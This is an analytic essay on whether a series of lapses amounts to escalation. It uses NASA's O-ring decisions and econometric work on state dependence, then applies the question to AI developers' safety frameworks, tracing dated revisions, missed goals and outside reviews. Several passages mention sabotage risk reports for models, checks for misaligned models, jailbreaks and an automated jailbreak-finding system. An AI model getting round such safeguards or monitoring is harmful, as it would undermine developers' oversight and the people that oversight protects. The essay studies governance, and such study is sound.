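The launches closely resemble escalation, because the damage NASA accepted grew and each acceptance made the next one easier. If every flight with a damaged seal counted as a lapse, the series would meet all three conditions. But it falls outside the definition because NASA's rules allowed the exceptions and its staff recorded them. People talked themselves into accepting a growing risk without deceiving anyone about the damage.

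The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves prepared the earlier charts that called the risk acceptable. This is better evidence of sincerity than signed paperwork, which people can sign without believing it. Schedules and budgets still matter in Vaughan's account, and cost shaped what people at NASA regarded as a serious problem. A booster manager said in an interview that faulty parachutes took up far more of each day than the O-rings, because NASA lost expensive boosters when parachutes failed, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

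The distinction affects the remedy. Threatening to punish liars would have done little at NASA, where people believed their own analysis. A limit on seal damage that stayed fixed even after successful flights might have helped. A fuller review at the highest level might also have helped, since engineers' day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they got there.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

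Economists call the causal explanation of repeated behaviour state dependence, meaning that an event changes the chance of its happening again. They call the dispositional explanation heterogeneity, meaning that people or firms differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, so those with a past event are more likely to have another even though the first did not cause the second. Criminologists draw the same distinction for repeat offenders. Nagin and Paternoster (2000), in *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, contrast a stable trait such as poor self-control with a process in which crime itself weakens the restraints on further crime.

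In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) uses urns of red and black balls to distinguish the two concepts in the title. Each person draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means the event happens. Under heterogeneity, the urns contain different mixtures, which never change. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mixture, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn.

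The two models give similar results for 1,000 hypothetical firms over two years. In the heterogeneity model, half of the firms have a 10% chance of a lapse each year and half have a 50% chance. In the state-dependence model, every firm starts with three red balls and seven black ones, and each lapse adds two red balls.

| Result | Heterogeneity | State dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that lapse in year 1 | 300 | 300 |
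| Chance of a lapse in year 2 after a lapse | 43% | 42% |
| Chance of a lapse in year 2 after a clean year | 24% | 30% |
| Firms that lapse only in year 1 | 170 | 175 |
| Firms that lapse only in year 2 | 170 | 210 |

In both models, firms with a past lapse are more likely to lapse again, so that pattern alone can't tell the models apart. The order of the lapses is more informative. If firms differ but never change, the number that lapse only in the first year should equal the number that lapse only in the second. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) gives the general rule that when types are stable and other conditions stay the same, rearranging the periods should not change a sequence's probability.

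An imbalance does not prove state dependence, however, because the firms may have changed for other reasons. Heckman describes another urn in which someone replaces some of the balls at random after every draw, whatever the result. Similarly, if a firm's staff gradually turn over, its recent lapses predict its next one better than its old lapses do, although none of them causes it. State dependence can also produce an equal balance. If a clean year added two black balls, just as a lapse adds two red ones, 175 firms would lapse only in the first year and 175 only in the second.

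With long records of many firms, including their clean years, researchers can compare each firm with its own usual rate instead of comparing careful firms with careless ones. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, past work made later work more likely for women beyond their childbearing years, even after allowing for lasting differences between them. Methods that handled those differences poorly greatly exaggerated the effect. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) reports a similar problem in a labour-market example, where a model that treated everyone as alike made state dependence look about twice as strong.

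Such comparisons need more than a few observations per firm. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) explains that short records make state dependence hard to identify. With three years of data, a researcher can hardly estimate a firm's usual rate of lapses, let alone tell whether one lapse changed it. Random assignment, as in the experiments on volunteers, avoids this problem.

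Data on companies give little support to the idea that offending generally leads to more offending. Kluin and colleagues describe a study by Simpson and Schell of workplace-safety violations at 55 paper, oil and steel companies. Companies with more past violations tended to have more later ones, but the companies committed fewer over time. This pattern would be expected if some companies were consistently worse than others while enforcement improved them all. In a study of 3,385 US companies by Simpson and others, the most frequent offenders, 2.9% of the total, came to offend less between 1996 and 2013. But these studies counted offences, and a company can commit fewer offences while each one gets larger. Kluin and colleagues found little research on whether corporate offences become more serious.

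### Three hard cases

Suppose two firms both have shortfalls of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, but one appoints a new chief executive before the third year. One dishonest person could account for the whole series at the firm that kept its chief executive. At the other firm, the board would have to have replaced one dishonest person with another. The reversal of earlier misstatements is a better explanation there, because the new chief executive inherits it. The predecessor's dulled conscience does not carry over, so the series could be an escalation at the firm without being one in any individual. But a new chief executive can also blame the old accounts on someone else, so hiding the problem instead is a fresh choice.

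In *The changing of the guard*, Simpson and Koper (1997) studied antitrust offending at 43 manufacturing companies over 22 years. Past offending predicted future offending, but a change in top management generally reduced it, whether the new leaders came from inside or outside the firm. This suggests that some of the persistence came from the people in charge, but it doesn't show whether they had always been inclined to offend or had become used to it. Boards may also replace managers when regulators are already watching, and that scrutiny could itself reduce offending.

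A firm may also loosen an estimate and disclose the change. If the café supplier discloses a cut in its allowance from 5% to 3% and the payment records support it, there is no lapse. If customers still fail to pay 5% of what they owe, disclosure doesn't make 3% correct, because the supplier can change its own estimate but not the accounting rules. Further disclosed cuts, to 2% and then 1%, would then be growing lapses against the same standard. They could still count as escalation if each cut made the next one harder to avoid, although investors who could see the cuts would be much better placed to object.

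A firm may also commit a single large offence after years of trivial ones. Suppose a company files minor paperwork late for ten years and then invents $2 million of sales. The lapses did not get more serious over those ten years, and the invented sales broke different rules, so this is not escalation without evidence of a link. One possible link is that managers learned from the late filings that nobody checked, as in Cheynel and colleagues' model.

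Investigators often find trivial lapses in a disgraced company's past because most companies have some. If 90% of all firms have minor violations on file, finding them at a particular firm raises the estimated chance of a large fraud there by a factor of only about 1.1, even if every firm that commits a large fraud has them.

### How little three lapses prove

Lapses can also grow larger over time by chance. Three lapses of different sizes can come in six orders, and only one runs from smallest to largest, so a random order produces a rising series one time in six. With four lapses, the chance is one in 24.

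Someone who examines several organisations is much more likely to find a rising order by chance. With five organisations and three lapses each, the probability that none shows a rising order is (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, so at least one will show it about 60% of the time.

| Lapses per organisation | Chance of a rising order at one organisation | Chance of a rising order at one or more of five |
|---|---|---|
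| 3 | 17% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4% |

These figures assume that nobody chose the organisations because of their latest lapse. In practice, a large lapse often prompts people to search the records. If the most recent of three lapses is already known to be the largest, only the order of the other two is unknown, so the chance of a rising series is one in two.

Flexible measurement causes a similar problem. An observer might rank three lapses by cost, by length of delay or by the number of people affected. If these rankings were unrelated, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one showed a rising order.

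Even a short series of lapses can be evidence of escalation. Suppose that 10 of every 100 organisations with three lapses are escalating and always produce a rising order, while the other 90 produce random orders. A rising order will appear at all 10 escalating organisations and about 15 of the others, so an observer who sees one should raise the chance of escalation from 10% to 40%. With four lapses, the figure would be about 73%. But if the alternative to escalation is steadily rising pressure rather than random order, the same series may be no evidence, because it would be expected under either explanation. An internal memo that links one lapse to the next, like the WorldCom discussions about restoring a ratio that false entries had produced, can be stronger evidence than several additional lapses.

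### Questions to ask about any record

1. Which standard was in force at each lapse, and did anyone change it before or after the lapse?
2. How large was each lapse, on a measure chosen in advance and adjusted for the size of the organisation?
3. What did the people responsible know at the time, and what did they disclose?
4. Is there a specific link between the lapses, such as a reversal, an inflated target or a precedent?
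5. Did outside pressure rise over the same period, and what did other organisations do under similar pressure?
6. Did the lapses continue after the people in charge changed?
7. Does the record include clean periods and organisations that recovered after a small lapse?
8. How many organisations and measures did the observer try before finding a rising series?

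## What AI developers changed and which dates they missed

To judge a series of lapses, readers need to know which rules were in force at the time of each one. AI developers wrote most of the relevant rules themselves, in their safety frameworks. In a typical framework, the developer describes a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, tests its models for that ability, and promises extra protection for any model that has it.

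Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers) and security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic calls these protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

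Other developers followed, and governments encouraged them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. They also promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

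Several companies published their frameworks just in time for the Paris summit, including Meta on February 3. Others missed the date. When the summit opened, the French developer Mistral AI had no framework and Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, reports that 12 companies had frameworks by early 2026.

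### The revisions in order

The table lists the main changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Looser" means the new text requires less of the developer than the old text. This can be reasonable if the old requirement served no purpose. The Anthropic entries come mainly from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Framework | Old wording, in brief | New wording, in brief | Direction | Developer's reason |
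|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Assess models every three months | Every six months, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Looser | Frequent tests crowded out better ones |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Ability to replicate autonomously triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more testing | Looser | The ability does not need those safeguards |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | No threshold for AI that advances AI research | Threshold added | Tighter | Progress could outpace risk assessment |
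| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | No recommended security level for each threshold | Level recommended for each | Tighter | Thieves could strip the safeguards from stolen weights |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up | Looser | Capabilities do not come in discrete levels |
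| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | No threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Threshold added | Tighter | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Other OpenAI policies deal with persuasion | Looser | Those policies suit it better |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | No exception for rivals' conduct | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser | The overall risk would already have changed |
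| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Looser | The main dangers do not depend on insider theft |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold added | Tighter | Models might change beliefs on a large scale |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Looser | A lone pause could let careless rivals set the pace |
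| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No regular report on overall risk | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of public goals | Tighter | Accountability and internal pressure |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Radiological and nuclear weapons covered | Removed | Looser | None given |
| Apr 2, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | AI that compresses two years of progress into one | The same, specified as overall progress and not researchers' productivity | Neutral | Readers found the wording unclear |
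| Apr 29, 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Trust cannot order an outside review | Trust can request one and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | AI that significantly helps expert teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | AI that replaces scarce specialists in making weapons as bad as COVID-19 or worse | Mixed | To match the threat more closely |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees do | Looser | Sensitive material in a growing company |
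| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | No duty to disclose redactions | Must disclose each one | Tighter | The last report already did so |

The trust in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

Anthropic has more rows partly because it revises its policy more often and logs the changes in more detail, so comparing the companies by their number of looser rows would be a mistake.

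### Anthropic's first shortfalls

The first date that Anthropic admitted missing was a minor one. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
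- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised sixfold safety margin between current models and dangerous ones.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy, published the same day, changed the rule for three of them. It extended the interval from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity about autonomy tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with a looser requirement to estimate how models would improve. Anthropic argued that the three-month deadline had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin. It fixed the fourth shortfall, weak testing techniques, by tracking such gaps more carefully.

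Version 2.0 also widened an exception that later became important. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, and it promised to press the US government to act in that case. The change was in a footnote, and the change log does not list it among the notable changes.

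In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the news site Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which alleged that the company had quietly dropped one of its earliest promises. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. This meant defining the tests for ASL-4 before building ASL-3 models.

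The change log shows that Anthropic removed this promise on March 31, 2025, before it released the model, so the release did not breach the policy in force at the time. The complaint about how Anthropic publicized the change has more substance. Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 on its updates page mentions the new thresholds and a general commitment to reconsider them, but not the promise that this commitment replaced. Obsolete later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from that page, did discuss the change.

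Anthropic's next revision, on May 14, 2025, narrowed the security standard on insiders. The company had to meet that standard later the same month, when it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Anthropic explained that for weapons the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

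### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains this commitment. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

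In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Second, governments had been slow to act, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

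Williams and Freund describe another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

Under version 2.2, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for models of that strength. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and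 the requirement to make the case.

Anthropic kept the protections already in place and promised to maintain ASL-3 or something at least as strong, but it moved a stricter standard, designed to stop state-level thieves, into its recommendations for the industry. Version 3.0 also added new commitments. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors with a highly capable model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

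How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old commitment was. Because of the 2024 exception, Anthropic could in principle have lowered its safeguards without changing the policy. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they think the company let people believe the commitment was binding and failed to correct them. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports.

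### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research and development (R&D) three times in 2026. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In the change log, Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledges that this one was partly substantive.

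Under the July version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second route requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. If capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year by Anthropic's measure, doubling the pace means growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

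With that last condition, Anthropic settled a question that had come up in discussion. It decided that if AI tools doubled the pace of research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged, this would not count, because its threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

The July version also let each Risk Report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. The next report, published on August 14, covered models as of July 15, the earliest date allowed. In it, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

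The gap was tiny. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. However, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it, in a personal post titled *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

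Anthropic then changed its assessment within days, which Zinner traced through the company's SEC filings for a share sale. On November 2, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On November 9, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. These last two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's overall progress and future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

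Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. Anthropic must pause only if it is clearly in the lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Weapons and a gap in the filters

Anthropic's May 2026 revision made its threshold for new kinds of weapons harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, not just help a team of experts. But the weapon's consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the February text required damage "far beyond" past catastrophes of that kind. A model that made it much easier for experts to design an extremely dangerous weapon, without replacing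 any of them, might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, the policy has required working classifiers all along. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic therefore retroactively raised its assessment of the risk in this category, though only to "low". If the gap left dangerous requests unfiltered, it is a more serious lapse than a three-day delay, because Anthropic had promised to maintain that protection. The disclosure is also an example of Anthropic making its own failures public in the new Risk Reports.

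### Dated goals on the roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap began in February 2026 and lists goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company promised to grade itself publicly and to try not to lower goals merely because it could not reach them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old versions of each goal, so readers can compare the promises with the results.

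Anthropic finished some goals on time or early. It planned to write an internal report on customer data retention by April 1 and completed it on March 29. It then had six weeks to set a new goal on the subject or announce that it would not, and on May 5 it announced that it would not. It also aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, a method of finding jailbreaks that would outperform the hundreds of outsiders to whom it offers rewards, and it completed this goal on October 6, 2026. The new automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers.

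It is unclear whether Anthropic met two of its deadlines. The company was due to choose and start its first "moonshot" security projects by April 1, and recorded on April 2 that it had done so. It was due to publish policy proposals by July 1, and recorded on July 8 that an existing document fulfilled the goal. The log does not include the completion date for either goal.

Anthropic postponed one goal, which was to finish the first phase of a study on extremely secure research facilities by May 15. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to September 30, saying it wanted to use the same people for broader security improvements. It also reported doubts that isolated networks would be feasible in the next year or two. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, with prototypes and a list of the necessary controls, but it had not focused on physical security. It met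 a separate September 30 target for a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular model.

The clearest shortfall concerns Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic aimed to check its training data systematically against the constitution and thoroughly test its methods for detecting misaligned models by October 1. It retired the goal on October 19. It had kept the constitution up to date and used the planned detection methods in its assessments, but had tested those methods less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routine checks of training data because, it said, they found nothing that other reviews had missed. If so, stopping them was sensible, but the public has only Anthropic's word for it.

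Anthropic had also reworded this goal in July. Originally it promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the deadline could now fall later.

None of the remaining goals had come due by December 5, 2026. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) gives these targets:

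- December 15, 2026: a policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.
- January 1, 2027: automated investigation of cyberattacks, and central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for signs of sabotage or theft.
- January 15, 2027: a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there will not be one.
- July 1, 2027: a strong majority of a long list of security improvements.

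Anthropic thought it could reach the threshold for automated research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by the time it did. It declared the threshold met on November 10, about seven weeks before the target date for the central records that its policy calls for at that threshold.

### A delay that no rule required

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had held back its latest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the model's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for its abilities. Anthropic gave its researchers six more weeks to improve the safeguards, and Amodei said the company could extend the delay in January. Anthropic also restricted employees' use of a model while strengthening monitoring, and planned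 to try waiting two weeks before using new models to train their successors.

The announcement is evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a commercial cost for safety, but it does not restore the old commitment. Since April the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the latest measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. Version 3.4 was still the current policy in early November.

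### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on April 15, 2025. The old version graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. The new version keeps only the high and critical levels. Before release, a model with high capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with critical capability also needs them during development.

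OpenAI's 2025 exception for rivals' conduct is similar to the one Anthropic had added six months earlier. OpenAI set conditions for relaxing a requirement. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and its two revisions in 2025 mostly added material. But in the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its own framework, published the same month, Meta committed to stop developing any model it assessed as a critical risk if it could not reduce that risk.

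The clearest missed deadline in the industry was xAI's. The draft framework it published for the Paris summit applied only to future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months, by May 10, 2025. It published the framework on August 20, more than three months late.

Other disputes concern documentation, which companies had seldom promised to publish by a particular date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until April 16. Critics accused Google of breaking its earlier promises to be open about new models. Google replied that the March release was experimental. OpenAI launched its research assistant, deep research, on February 2, 2025, and published the safety report on February 25. It released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at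 the frontier.

Because of these delays, the public could use a model for weeks before outside experts could read how the company had tested it. Whether the delays were breaches depends on whether an experimental or lesser model counts as a significant release, and the companies kept some discretion to decide that.

### What SB 53 makes enforceable

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, nobody could fine a developer in the United States simply for ignoring its own safety framework. The law applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who raise serious safety concerns. The state's attorney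 general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 sets no capability thresholds and allows a company to loosen its framework. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a commitment than to revise it.

SB 53 may also not cover every promise a developer has made. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses its legal duties in separate compliance documents. Missing a roadmap goal therefore does not automatically violate the law, even though the public may see it as a broken safety promise.

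In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI broke the new law, SB 53, by releasing it without them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to act independently for long periods. Its tests suggested this model lacked the second ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project's case depends on reading the requirement as covering every model with high cyber capability.

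### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. Their 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covered how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting practices already in use. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept. The researchers also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the change.

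These scores measure only what companies wrote. A company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly because it described careful protections poorly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also looks at conduct and asks a panel of experts to award grades. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, none of the eight companies received more than a C+.

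METR examined one company's evidence more closely than either group did. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been as low as Anthropic thought.

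For a second assessment, METR studied extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to take METR's word.

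## Whether the AI record fits an escalation pattern

A critic who sees a slippery slope in the AI developers' record has to defend four claims:

1. The revisions and missed dates were lapses.
2. They grew.
3. Earlier ones made later ones likelier or larger.
4. The series is heading for a serious breach, which will come when keeping a commitment would be very expensive.

Anthropic's record is the best to test because it is the longest and most detailed. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made too few revisions to form much of a series.

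### Revisions and broken promises

A developer that changes its policy before acting on the change has broken no standard in force, so most of the revisions don't count as breaches. At Anthropic, that leaves the four shortfalls it admitted in 2024 and probably the eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

Critics reply that Anthropic also made promises outside the written policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects many of their replies to the February 2026 rewrite. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. If so, some people took jobs at Anthropic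 partly because of a promise it later withdrew, and publishing a new version of the policy does not undo that.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, answered that no version of the policy had made clear how binding a "commitment" was in a document that the company expected to amend. He conceded that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be. But he maintained that Anthropic follows the published policies in force at the time.

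Both sides may be right, because they are applying different standards. Dropping the pause commitment was a lapse judged by what employees told people, but not by the written policy. A critic can use either standard but has to apply it consistently. The written policy gives few lapses to form a series, and while there may be more under the spoken standard, the evidence for them is mostly people's memories of private conversations.

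### Two fair readers, two different trends

Suppose the critic still counts revisions, arguing that a run of them can matter as much as a run of breaches. Two readers rate the main revisions that loosened Anthropic's commitments from 1 to 5 by how much promised protection each removed. Reader A thinks the pause commitment was binding until February 2026. Reader B agrees with Williams and Freund that the exception for rivals' conduct had already made every commitment conditional in principle. The ratings are hypothetical, but a reasonable person could defend either set.

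| Revision | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: less frequent testing, wider exception for rivals' conduct | 2 | 4 |
| March 2025: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | 2 | 1 |
| May 2025: more insiders left out of the security standard | 3 | 1 |
| February 2026: no pause commitment | 5 | 3 |
| July 2026: fewer employees see unredacted Risk Reports | 1 | 1 |

Reader A would have seen escalation in February 2026, but the series fell back in July. Reader B sees a large change at the start, another in 2026, and little change otherwise. They disagree mainly about a 2024 footnote, which can reasonably be read either way.

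Rating the safeguards actually in place would give a third result. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards in February 2026, so the revision that caused the most outrage would count as no reduction. Which measure to use depends on whether today's models or later ones pose the greater danger, and Anthropic's old commitment was mostly about later ones.

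The ratings also leave out everything Anthropic added. Giving credit for the new Risk Reports would lower the February score, though by how much is again a matter of judgement.

The breaches alone don't grow steadily more serious either. The classifier gap disclosed in August 2026 was much more serious than the late evaluations of 2024, but the roadmap goal that Anthropic missed in October 2026 was not binding. With so few events, even a steady increase would have been weak evidence of escalation, since chance often produces one.

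### Did one change lead to the next?

In the one documented case of a lapse contributing to a revision, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval partly because it had overrun the old one. But a longer interval makes another missed deadline less likely, whereas overstating profit makes the next target harder for a manager to meet.

Anthropic's exception for rivals' conduct is a better candidate for escalation. In October 2024, the company reasoned that its own restraint would achieve little if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards. In February 2026, it applied much the same reasoning to its whole policy. The first decision may have made the second easier to accept, as each decision at NASA to fly with damaged O-rings made the next one easier.

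Some critics think the pattern started before the scaling policy existed. Ruben Bloom, whom thezvi quotes, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did push the frontier, he said, the scaling policy became the new reason to trust it, and then the company withdrew that assurance too. Thezvi describes the earlier assurance as an impression that Anthropic never corrected, and acknowledges that the company may not strictly have promised anything. The two withdrawals would also be expected if Anthropic had always been willing to adapt its commitments to circumstances, in which case the first need not have caused the second.

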